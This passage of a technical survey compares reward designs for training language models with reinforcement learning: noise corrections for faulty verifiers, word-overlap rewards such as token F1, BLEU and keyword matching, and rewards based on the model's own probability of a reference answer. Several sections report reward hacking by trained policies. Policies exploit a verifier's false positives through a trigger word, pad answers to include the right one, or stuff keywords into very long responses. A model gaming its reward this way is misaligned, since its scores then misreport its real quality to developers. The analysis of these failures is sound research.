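El Mansouri and colleagues tested their correction with real reward models, whose scores they converted to 0 or 1. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, the correction added 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another. In some tests with artificial errors, the corrected Llama model beat the one trained on perfect rewards, by 71.0% to 65.7% in one case. Removing errors can't explain that difference, because perfect rewards have no errors to remove. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but the difference could be variation between runs.

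Cai and colleagues estimated the error rates from a fifth of the training data, after altering half of the correct answers to make them wrong. For GSM8K, this still requires about 1,500 problems with known answers. It also measures how often a reward model accepts artificial mistakes, which may differ from the policy's own mistakes. They say that an error in the estimate matters less for the forward correction, because that correction never divides by J. The backward correction gets worse when a developer overestimates the error rates.

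Neither the backward nor the forward correction can fix an error that the policy learns to exploit. For the trigger word that appears in 2% of wrong rollouts, the backward correction gives 1 to an accepted response and −0.02 to a rejected one, so a wrong response containing the word still earns the full reward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains when the verifier's errors depend on a response's style. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. They also report that nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can exploit.

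Replacing the faulty verifier with a trusted one for some of the steps works better, but it takes a lot of resources. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using a perfect verifier every ten steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse took a perfect verifier every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Which kind of error does more harm?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they survey that the structure of errors matters more than their frequency. Exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slow training. This explains some apparent contradictions between studies. Those that found an imperfect verifier good enough had mostly flipped rewards at random, whereas the study that reported noisy data to be destructive used wrong labels based on the model's own mistakes.

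The survey leaves open whether developers should put precision first, as Plesner recommends, or maximise J, as Rad and colleagues do. The case for precision rests partly on the Python experiment, where false positives did more harm than false negatives at equal J, but that was a single comparison on problems the policy rarely solved. Cai and colleagues' experiments with real verifiers give the case some support. Rewards from a language model judge produced lower average accuracy than the stricter rule for all four policies, and left the Llama model worse than before training. But the judge may also have rejected more correct answers than the rule did, so false positives may not be the only cause.

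Other results favour leniency. Huang and colleagues improved training by accepting more correct answers, with a small loss of precision. Gupta and Joshi also cite a verifier whose precision was only 25% to 39%. It improved training when researchers used its verdicts to weight votes among the policy's answers, but harmed training when they used the same verdicts to discard answers.

El Mansouri and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with either recommendation. One of their reward models, AceMath-7B-RM, had a false-positive rate of 0.02 and a J of 0.59, while the other, a Llama-based model, had a false-positive rate of 0.22 and a J of 0.46. AceMath was better on both measures, yet without correction it trained the weaker policy in all three comparisons on GSM8K. In the most extreme case, its policy scored 52.5% and the other model's policy scored 64.0%. One possible reason is that the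 error rates were measured on altered answers rather than the policy's own responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

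## Can word overlap with a reference text stand in for exact match?

On long text, an exact-match reward gives almost every rollout a 0, so GRPO usually has no differences in reward to learn from. A developer can keep the stored reference and the simple scoring program but give partial credit, with a reward that rises with the number of words a rollout shares with the reference. Two long rollouts rarely get the same overlap score, so nearly every group contains differences in reward, but these are useful only if they track quality.

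### How the scores work

Token F1 ignores word order and counts shared words. *ZeroSearch* (2025), a method for training models to use a search engine, writes it as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times IN}{PN + RN}$$

where $IN$ is the number of words the two texts share, $PN$ the number of words in the policy's answer and $RN$ the number in the reference. If the reference is "Barack Obama", the answer "President Barack Obama" gets 4/5 = 0.8 instead of 0. "Michelle Obama" gets 0.5, although she is a different person.

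BLEU, which dates from 2002 and was designed for machine translation, also takes account of word order. For $n$ from 1 to 4, it measures $p_n$, the share of the rollout's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\; e^{1-r/c}\big)\cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big)$$

The first factor penalises a rollout whose length $c$ is less than the reference's length $r$. The weights $w_n$ are usually 1/4 each, which makes the second factor a geometric mean. Suppose the reference is "You should not take these tablets with alcohol".

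| Response | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take these tablets with alcohol | Yes | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| You should not take tablets with alcohol | Yes | 0 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Avoid drinking while you are on this medicine | Yes | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| You should take these tablets with alcohol | No | 0 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

The last response drops the word "not". All seven of its words appear in the reference, as do five of its six word pairs, three of its five triples and two of its four four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these four fractions is 0.71, and the length penalty lowers the score to 0.61. Dropping the harmless word "these" lowers the score more, because removing a word from that position breaks more of the long sequences and BLEU doesn't account for what the word means.

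If these four responses formed a GRPO group, exact match would produce no update. Token F1 would give the dangerous sentence an advantage of +0.70 and the free paraphrase −1.71, and BLEU would give them +0.57 and −1.68. Either overlap metric would therefore produce an update, but part of that update would be wrong, because it would make the dangerous sentence more likely and the paraphrase less likely.

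### Partial credit on short answers

Rewarding word overlap should do less harm when the answer is a name or a date, because there are fewer ways to rephrase it. Several groups have tested this on policies that search Wikipedia before answering factual questions. *Search-R1* (2025) rewards only exact matches, while *ReSearch* (2025) combines token F1 with a reward for correct formatting.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compared these rewards on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 0.8-billion-parameter model. They trained it three times with each reward, using different random seeds. Training used GRPO with groups of five rollouts, on questions that require two to four linked facts. The table gives averages over seven question-answering benchmarks at the best checkpoint within the first 180 steps. Before training, the model's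 exact-match score was 0.092.

| Training reward | Exact match | Range over three seeds | Token F1 | Answer contains the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.249–0.301 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| Token F1 | 0.305 | 0.283–0.318 | 0.393 | 0.370 |
| Token F1, with 0.1 for a well-formed answer that shares no words | 0.307 | 0.292–0.322 | 0.389 | 0.353 |

Training on exact match gave the lowest score with every seed, even when the test was also exact match. A likely reason is that a small model seldom matches the reference. Early in training, about 4.7% of rollouts did. If all questions were equally hard, 79% of groups of five would contain no match. The true share is probably higher because questions differ in difficulty. Jayadas and colleagues propose this explanation but did not record how much rewards varied within groups. They also say that larger groups might help as much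 as a more graded reward.

Partial credit doesn't seem to have taught the policy to answer better once it had finished searching. Among multi-hop test questions where the policy completed its answer after two searches, the exact-match policies were right 38.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for token F1 and 34.1% for token F1 with the 0.1 minimum. This comparison is imperfect because the policies completed different sets of questions. But the exact-match policies failed to produce a usable answer in 22.8% of all multi-hop rollouts, compared with 12.7% for token F1 and 5.0% for token F1 with the minimum. Token F1 usually gives some reward for completing an answer, whereas exact match gives a completed wrong answer the same 0 as a rollout that runs out of space.

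The ranking in the table is also less certain than it looks. If the rewards were equally good, a particular one would still come last in all three seeds one time in 27. Jayadas and colleagues also chose each checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report, which adds noise, and only one of the gaps between exact match and token F1, 6.9 points, is clearly larger than that noise. When training in that pair of runs continued to step 310, the exact-match policy rose from 0.249 to 0.318 while the token-F1 policy reached 0.352, so the gap may partly reflect slower early learning with exact match.

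Results on larger models are mixed. *R1-Searcher* (2025) found token F1 best on a 7-billion-parameter model, with an average improvement of up to 52.6% over exact match. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), plain token F1 did worse than exact match, with the policy increasingly giving no answer. The paper attributes this to missing and wrong answers both earning 0, but that is also true of exact match, so it doesn't explain the difference. Subtracting 0.1 when the policy skipped the search and another 0.1 when it skipped the answer stabilised training, and token F1 then did better than exact match. The 0.8-billion-parameter model did not stop answering under plain token F1, and nobody has shown what triggers the problem.

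*ZeroSearch* reports a different failure: a policy rewarded for exact matches wrote very long answers to raise its chance of including the right one. A strict comparison would score such answers 0, so the check was presumably more lenient than its name suggests. Token F1 discourages padding because each extra word increases $PN$, the response's word count, and so lowers the score. A correct two-word answer inside a 40-word response scores 4/42, or about 0.10.

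### BLEU as a reward for instruction following

Researchers used overlap scores as training rewards before RLVR. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, released a software library that offered BLEU and similar scores as rewards for tasks such as translation and summarisation. They evaluated each task with several metrics, because a policy can raise any single score without writing better text. Earlier attempts to optimise BLEU had also led to unstable training and poor output.

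Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tried word overlap again with modern language models and general requests. They first took 889 prompts for which a user had seen two models' responses and preferred one. With five references, all written by strong language models, the response with the higher BLEU score was the one the user preferred 74.2% of the time. Two reward models agreed with the user 76.7% and 77.6% of the time (the paper's introduction gives the second figure as 75.6%). Always choosing the longer response matched the user's preference 65.1% of the time, so BLEU beat this crude rule by about nine percentage points.

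The references had to be good and of a suitable length. With one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was above 72%, but it fell to 60.9% with references from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. In one example, the user asked for the world population in 2000 in two languages. The response that gave the correct 6.1 billion under the right headings shared more word sequences with the reference than the one that gave 6.955 billion. Overlap can therefore reward facts and formatting when the reference contains them. Agreement was poor in mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent expressions often look different.

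High agreement on such pairs doesn't guarantee a good training reward. The two responses came from different models and may have differed a lot, whereas GRPO has to rank eight responses from the same policy. Chang and colleagues therefore trained three models using BLEU against a single reference as the reward. They started from 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's response had the lowest BLEU score. The table gives averages over four benchmarks of general requests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

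| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, brief fine-tuning only) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

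Random rewards had greatly raised Qwen's mathematics scores, but here they barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one. The gains from BLEU therefore depended on the information in the reward. They were 89% as large as the reward model's gains for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 61% as large for the smaller one. But direct imitation of the same references for the same number of steps did at least as well as BLEU on both Qwen models. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is entirely fair, since a step means something different in each. Still, the results give little reason to prefer BLEU to imitation if good references are already available.

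On a set of creative tasks, where a single reference might be expected to hurt most, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7, close to the 67.2 of the model trained with a reward model. The BLEU-trained model's style did change, and it began 27.1% of its responses with "Certainly!" BLEU can't explain this change, since fewer than 1% of the references contain the phrase. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a slight existing tendency.

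The choice of prompts mattered as much as the choice of reward. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training on the prompts with the lowest initial scores and 40.7 after training on random prompts. Training on the easiest prompts gave an average of 33.4, slightly below the model's score before training. One reason may be that a very low BLEU score often marks a response that ignores the request. In one example, the untrained model answered a request for headlines with program code and some Korean. Word overlap is good at separating such a response from a relevant one, but it is less effective at separating responses when all eight rollouts are already relevant.

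Changing the source of the references had almost as large an effect. On the same number of hard prompts, training with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of only 34.6. Those references averaged 670 tokens, but training cut off every rollout at 512, so the policy often could not have matched their length.

Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen the outputs before, compared 120 pairs of responses from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One rated the BLEU version better or tied in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model version in the remaining 47.5%. Where both annotators had a preference, their agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34. These results are compatible with equal quality or a modest advantage for either reward.

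### Matching keywords instead of every word

A good response could leave out many of the words in a reference. RLVRR, a method proposed by Jiang and colleagues, therefore compares only keywords and checks style separately. A language model prepares the keywords and the style checks before training, so the reward needs only ordinary code during training. The model first lists the points a response should cover, then picks keywords of one or two words from the reference for each point.

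The program finds those keywords in the rollout and in the reference and keeps them in the order in which they appear, including repeats. For key point $m$, this gives a list $K_y^m$ for the rollout and $K_z^m$ for the reference. The score depends on their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of keywords that occurs in the same order in both, though not necessarily side by side. Averaged over $M$ key points, the content reward is

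$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathrm{len}\big(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\mathrm{len}(K_z^m),\, \mathrm{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

Suppose the reference's keywords for one key point are "alcohol", "drowsiness" and "driving". A rollout with the same words in the same order scores 3/3. One that reverses them scores 1/3, because no two keywords remain in order. A rollout that repeats the sequence four times has twelve keywords, so it scores 3/12. Order matters only within a key point, so the policy can put the points themselves in any order. With several references, the program uses the best match for each point.

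The style reward is a weighted sum of three to six short Python checks, each returning true or false, for features such as length, paragraphs and formatting. The total reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Jiang and colleagues trained models on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and compared RLVRR with supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and BLEU. The table gives averages over five benchmarks of open-ended requests.

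| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

On Qwen2.5-3B, RLVRR also beat rewards based on the policy's own probability of the reference (27.5) and on a language model's grading of responses with a rubric (28.3). The averages are a rough measure because they combine four percentages with a benchmark scored from 1 to 10, which therefore has little effect on them.

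RLVRR's lead over fine-tuning on ten times as many prompts is small, at 0.6 points on the smallest model. The comparison also overstates the saving in data, since RLVRR used three references per prompt and fine-tuning used one. With a single reference, RLVRR averaged 30.7, about the same as fine-tuning's 30.5. Its lead over the reward model depended on the style checks, and without them its average fell to 28.3.

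Without the content reward, the average fell to 18.1. Replacing the ordered comparison with a simple count of how many keywords appeared gave one of the worst results in the study, 17.8, because the policy learned to write extremely long responses that included as many keywords as possible. The ordered comparison used the same keywords but penalised repetition and disorder, and it gave the best result in the study.

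Keyword rewards can also be combined with exact match. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 10,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with an exact-match-style check and half open-ended requests with RLVRR. It averaged 51.9 on mathematics and 30.7 on open-ended requests. Training on mathematics alone gave the same mathematics average but only 22.6 on open-ended requests. Using RLVRR on the mathematics problems as well did not improve the mathematics average, which was 51.1.

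### Why the two studies disagree about BLEU

Chang and colleagues describe BLEU as competitive with a reward model, whereas Jiang and colleagues place it well behind both a reward model and supervised fine-tuning. Their results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. BLEU did worse than the reward model on every Qwen model in both studies, by 1.3 to 2.4 points in Chang's and 5.0 to 5.7 in Jiang's. In Chang's study, BLEU beat supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen models only when fine-tuning made a single pass through the data. Fine-tuning made three passes in Jiang's study.

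Prompt selection could account for much of the remaining difference. Jiang and colleagues sampled prompts at random, and in the other study BLEU did 4.6 points worse with random prompts than with hard ones. The reward model did about equally well whether Chang and colleagues selected prompts by BLEU or by the reward model's own scores. Selecting hard prompts may therefore be necessary for BLEU but not for a reward model. The second study also used a newer reward model, which ranked first on a public leaderboard, while the one in the first study ranked eleventh.

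References and training setup probably matter too. GPT-4o mini wrote all the references in the second study, whereas people wrote nearly half of those in the first. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-3B on Arena-Hard against the same older GPT-4 model, and the untrained model scored about 7 in each. Training with a reward model raised the score to 12.8 in one study and 33.7 in the other, while training with BLEU raised it to 11.0 and 26.6, respectively. The scores differ much more between studies than between rewards, so a BLEU score from one study can't be meaningfully compared with a reward-model score from the other.

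The choice of benchmarks may have widened the gap. Two of the second study's five benchmarks test whether a response obeys explicit constraints, such as a required format, and copying a phrase does little to satisfy them. The judge is a less likely cause, because both studies used GPT-4.1 mini. It could still have biased both studies' results in the same direction, for example by giving higher scores to responses that resemble those of other OpenAI models.

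### Errors that better matching does not remove

The keyword method still does not detect a missing "not". If the keywords for the medicine example are "tablets" and "alcohol", the correct warning and the dangerous advice both get full marks for content. The paraphrase about drinking gets 0 unless another reference uses its words.

Evidence on factual accuracy is mixed. Chang and colleagues checked the claims in Qwen2.5-7B's responses against web searches and found that the BLEU-trained version scored higher than the reward-model version on two sets of questions (89.0 to 87.0 and 54.2 to 50.5) and about the same on a third. The score reflects how many claims the search results support, but not whether a response answers the question. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained policies both gave the false answer that Facebook had not changed its company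 name, while the fine-tuned model gave the correct one, that the company became Meta Platforms in 2021.

Rewarding overlap also limits a policy to the quality of its references. A response that corrects an error in the reference or explains a point more clearly loses reward for every word it changes. When Jiang and colleagues generated the references and checks with Llama3-70B-Instruct instead of GPT-4o mini, RLVRR's average on Qwen2.5-3B fell from 31.1 to 28.9, about the same as the 28.8 obtained with a reward model.

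## Can the model's own probability of the reference serve as the reward?

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it did not write, so the policy's own probability of the reference answer can serve as a reward. If a chain of thought is useful, the reference should be more probable after it than after a confused one. A developer can therefore reward reasoning that makes the reference more probable. This method requires no verifier or string matching, whereas word overlap compares two finished texts without regard to meaning.

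The policy generates a chain of thought $z$ and stops where its answer would begin. The program then appends the reference answer $a^*$ and runs the policy over the whole text to record the probability of each token in the reference. This takes a single pass, rather than the one pass per token needed to generate an answer, because the model can process all positions of an existing text at once.

The program has to choose carefully where to join the two texts. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a tokenizer may split the end of the tag before the answer differently depending on what follows it, so they cut the text just before the tag's closing bracket. Training became unstable when they cut after the whole tag instead.

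### The same average as exact match, with less noise

Zhou and colleagues use the probability of the whole reference as the reward, in a method they call VeriFree. If only the exact string $a^*$ counts as correct, this probability is the average exact-match reward after that chain of thought:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]\big]=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[a=a^*]=\pi(a^*\mid x,z)$$

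The two rewards also give the same update on average. VeriFree's update never has higher variance, because it calculates the probability of the reference answer and so avoids the randomness of sampling an answer.

Suppose the policy has written two chains of thought for the bottle problem, and would give the reference answer, 1250, with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.6 after the second. If it samples one answer after each chain, exact match gives both chains the same reward 58% of the time and rewards only the worse one 6% of the time. VeriFree uses the probabilities themselves as rewards, so the chains always get 0.9 and 0.6.

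For each chain of thought, the gradient is

$$\pi(a^*\mid x,z)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(a^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets makes the chain of thought more probable. The second makes the reference more probable given that chain, as supervised fine-tuning would, but its weight is low if the chain made the reference improbable. In practice, Zhou and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other rollouts from the first term's weight.

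The VeriFree experiments trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree, and to 65.9% when a trained verifier model supplied the reward. For the two smaller models, the methods differed by at most half a point. VeriFree thus matched a verifier without keeping a second model in memory.

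VeriFree's training references all had fewer than seven tokens, which suits the method. If the reference is 8/5 and the policy would write 1.6 after sound reasoning, the reference may get a probability of only 0.05, so VeriFree has low recall, as string comparison does. Accuracy improved slightly when Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to the MATH training data.

VeriFree also fails on long text for the same reason as exact match. The probability calculated earlier for a 200-token proof is so small that the usual 32-bit number format would store it as zero. VeriFree doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, which could in principle enlarge small differences between them. GRPO does, but implementations add a constant to the denominator that would be much larger than the standard deviation here, so the differences would stay tiny.

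### Other ways to combine the token probabilities

Let $p_t$ be the probability of the $t$-th of the reference's $n$ tokens. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, reward the mean of these probabilities instead of their product. A log-probability reward adds up their logarithms, which is also the quantity that pretraining maximises. JEPO, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, averages the reference's probability over a group of $G$ chains of thought and then takes the logarithm:

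$$r_{\mathrm{RLPR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}p_t,\qquad r_{\log}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t,\qquad r_{\mathrm{JEPO}}=\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\pi(a^*\mid x,z_i)$$

JEPO computes one reward for the whole group of chains, so each chain's advantage is that reward minus the reward computed without that chain.

The table compares the rewards on a three-token reference whose first token is unlikely. The probabilities for chains A and B come from an example by Yu and colleagues. Chain C keeps the unlikely token's probability the same and raises that of a likely token. The JEPO advantages are calculated as if these three chains were the whole group.

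| Chain of thought | Token probabilities | VeriFree | RLPR | Log-probability | JEPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.0063 | 0.537 | −5.07 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.05, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.0315 | 0.550 | −3.46 | +0.81 |
| C | 0.01, 0.70, 0.99 | 0.0069 | 0.567 | −4.97 | −0.24 |

RLPR ranks chain C highest, while the other three rewards put B well ahead. Yu and colleagues chose the mean because the product gives A and B very different scores for a slight difference on one token, which may only be a choice between synonyms. That concern is reasonable, but the unlikely token can also determine the meaning. Suppose the reference is "You should not take these tablets with alcohol" and each word is one token. A chain of thought that overlooks the danger might lower the probability of "not" from 0.90 to 0.02. The log-probability would then fall by 3.8, but the mean would fall by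 only 0.11.

A log-probability reward can therefore penalize a missing "not", which barely changes a word-overlap score. However, the penalty would be the same if "tablets" had a probability of 0.02 because the policy preferred "pills".

If the log-probability were the reward and each chain were compared with the average of the other two, the advantages of A, B and C would be −0.85, +1.56 and −0.71. JEPO penalises the weak chains, A and C, less because B alone supplies most of the group's average probability. Tang and colleagues prefer JEPO's measure because the average log-probability underestimates the logarithm of the policy's overall chance of giving the reference. JEPO's estimate gets closer to that value as the group grows.

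According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, NOVER, another method from 2025, uses the geometric mean of the per-token perplexities. In the example, the mean is 5.4 for chain A, 3.2 for B and 5.2 for C, where lower is better. For any single reference, this measure ranks chains of thought in the same order as the log-probability.

The log-probability and JEPO updates also contain a supervised term that makes the reference more probable after every chain of thought, good or bad. Zhou and colleagues object that if a chain concludes there are 7 apples when the correct answer is 6, the update still trains the policy to write 6 after it. Tang and colleagues found that a weight between 0 and 0.01 on this term tended to work best for short mathematical answers, which supports the objection, but they needed a weight of about 1 for proofs.

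### Results on short answers

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical prompts and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. RLPR scored 53.6, compared with 52.6 for a rule-based verifier, 52.0 for General-Reasoner with its trained verifier, and 49.4 for VeriFree. On a Llama model, RLPR beat the rule-based verifier by a wider margin, 42.3 to 38.5.

The 4.2-point gap between RLPR and VeriFree doesn't isolate the effect of averaging token probabilities, because the two methods differ in other ways. RLPR subtracts the score that the reference gets without any chain of thought, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Subtracting the same number from every reward in a group doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so this step affects them only by giving every chain that lowers the score the same reward of 0. RLPR also drops prompts whose rewards vary little, and VeriFree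 uses different training data.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward and keeping the rest of the setup the same. Their short-answer data were about 7,000 problems from MATH and 39,000 from DeepScaleR. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token, averaged over two runs with 32 rollouts per prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to answer without a chain of thought.

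| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Exact match | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |

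All four rewards greatly improve accuracy, and the differences between them are mostly small. Kwiatkowski and colleagues state that every variant based on probabilities beats exact match, but log-probability scores slightly below exact match for Qwen on DeepScaleR. Their exact-match check was stricter than the verifiers developers usually choose, and they used it for both training and testing. The table therefore doesn't show how these rewards compare with a more lenient rule.

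The rewards produce different policies despite their similar accuracy. When the Llama model sampled its answers on MATH instead of decoding greedily, the log-probability policy scored 34.7% and the exact-match policy 41.4%. But the log-probability policy had a lower perplexity on the reference answers, 2.2, compared with 13.9 after exact-match training and 7.1 with VeriFree. A log-probability reward heavily penalises a policy that assigns the right answer a probability near zero, so the policy learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes draws a wrong one.

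This difference may explain why papers disagree about JEPO. Zhou and colleagues describe it as consistently worse than training with a verifier, but Tang and colleagues report that the version in the formula above matched a symbolic verifier on held-out MATH problems. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that the weaker log-probability results came from sampling answers. They tested JEPO with four rollouts per prompt, found it up to 2.6 points better than plain log-probability in three cases and 0.7 points worse in the fourth, and concluded that its extra complexity was not worthwhile.

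*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) also compared exact match with a log-probability reward on the same data. Both averaged 31.5% on mathematics and science, but log-probability scored higher on four general benchmarks, 36.4% to 34.6%. GeneralThinker adds separate credit for each token in the chain of thought. It shows the policy the correct answer and measures how much more probable each reasoning token is than under a frozen reference copy that has not seen the answer. Tokens with larger increases get a larger share of the credit.

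When Piao and Park added this token-level signal without limits, the average on the general tests fell to 34.3%. They then capped extreme values and prevented the signal from reversing the sign of a rollout's advantage, which raised the averages to 34.0% on mathematics and science and 37.0% on the general tests. They caution that the signal may reward tokens that merely reveal the answer. All their tests compare final answers exactly, so they don't measure the signal's effect on long text.

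### Results on proofs and general instructions

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 proofs from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with responses. They trained with four rollouts per prompt. The table shows the perplexity of the reference (lower is better), followed by the average chain-of-thought length in tokens in brackets. Supervised fine-tuning used no chain of thought, so its five tokens are only formatting.

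| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
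| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |

On proofs, the probability reward left both models unchanged, as expected from the length calculation. The log-probability reward lowered Llama's perplexity from 3.62 to 3.04, the same result as supervised fine-tuning. But the chain of thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9, so the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered. This left little for the reinforcement-learning part of the update to improve, and the update became mostly the supervised term.

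On Alpaca, the probability reward made Llama's perplexity worse but improved Qwen's from 4.04 to 3.66, still far from the 2.44 that fine-tuning reached. The chain of thought also became shorter in both models. Alpaca's responses vary in length, and the shortest ones may have had high enough probabilities to produce an update. In that case, a small part of the data would have accounted for most of the training.

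Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-probability is the only reward that works well in every setting, but the case against mean token probability is weaker than this suggests. Its perplexity is within 0.03 of log-probability's on all the long-answer data, and its greedy accuracy on short answers is similar. Its main disadvantage is higher perplexity on short answers (2.95 compared with 2.21 for Llama on MATH), which matters only to a developer who needs the policy to give realistic probabilities.

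### Why the chain of thought disappears

Before reinforcement learning, the models tend to give the reference a higher log-probability after a shorter chain of thought. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured this by sampling 1,000 chains of thought from the Llama model for each of 100 problems. Across all the proof problems, longer chains went with slightly higher log-probabilities, but among chains for the same problem, longer ones clearly went with lower log-probabilities. Since the update compares only chains for the same problem, it favours short ones from the start.

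On MATH, the relationship was also negative, and the chain of thought became shorter early in training but later recovered. With the probability itself as the reward, the relationship within each problem was slightly positive, and the chain did not shrink. This explanation fits the results on mathematics, but it covers only why the chain starts to shrink, not why it never recovers on proofs.

A stronger Kullback–Leibler penalty kept the chain of thought from shrinking as much, and so did a penalty for each token it fell short of a minimum length. But both penalties made the reference less probable, so the forced reasoning did not help the policy predict the proof.

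Another possible cause was that the models had no practice in writing a long proof after a chain of thought. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore first trained a model to predict reference answers after chains of thought that the original model had written. In later reinforcement learning, its chains of thought settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of almost disappearing, but it still reached only the same perplexity as a model fine-tuned with the same amount of computation.

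They suggest that long chains of thought may take longer to train because it is harder to identify which of many tokens helped. They acknowledge that this would not explain why, on short answers, the chain shrinks with log-probability rewards but not with probability rewards, and that if it were the cause, the length penalty should have worked. They also suggest that a model can reason internally while writing a long answer, but that a short answer has too few tokens for this. They propose testing this second explanation on answers of intermediate length.

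The reference proof may also make the chain of thought redundant, because the policy predicts each token given all the earlier tokens of the reference. In the proof that $n^3-n$ is divisible by 6, the first line factors the expression into $(n-1)n(n+1)$. A chain of thought could help predict that line, but the line then provides the main idea needed to predict the rest of the proof. A boxed number doesn't contain any reasoning that could replace the chain of thought.

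### A different result with longer training

Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the same collection, using either JEPO or supervised fine-tuning. At both sizes, the model trained with JEPO gave the reference proofs in the test set a higher probability after the same number of passes through the data. That probability also levelled off at a higher value with JEPO, so further fine-tuning would probably not have closed the gap.

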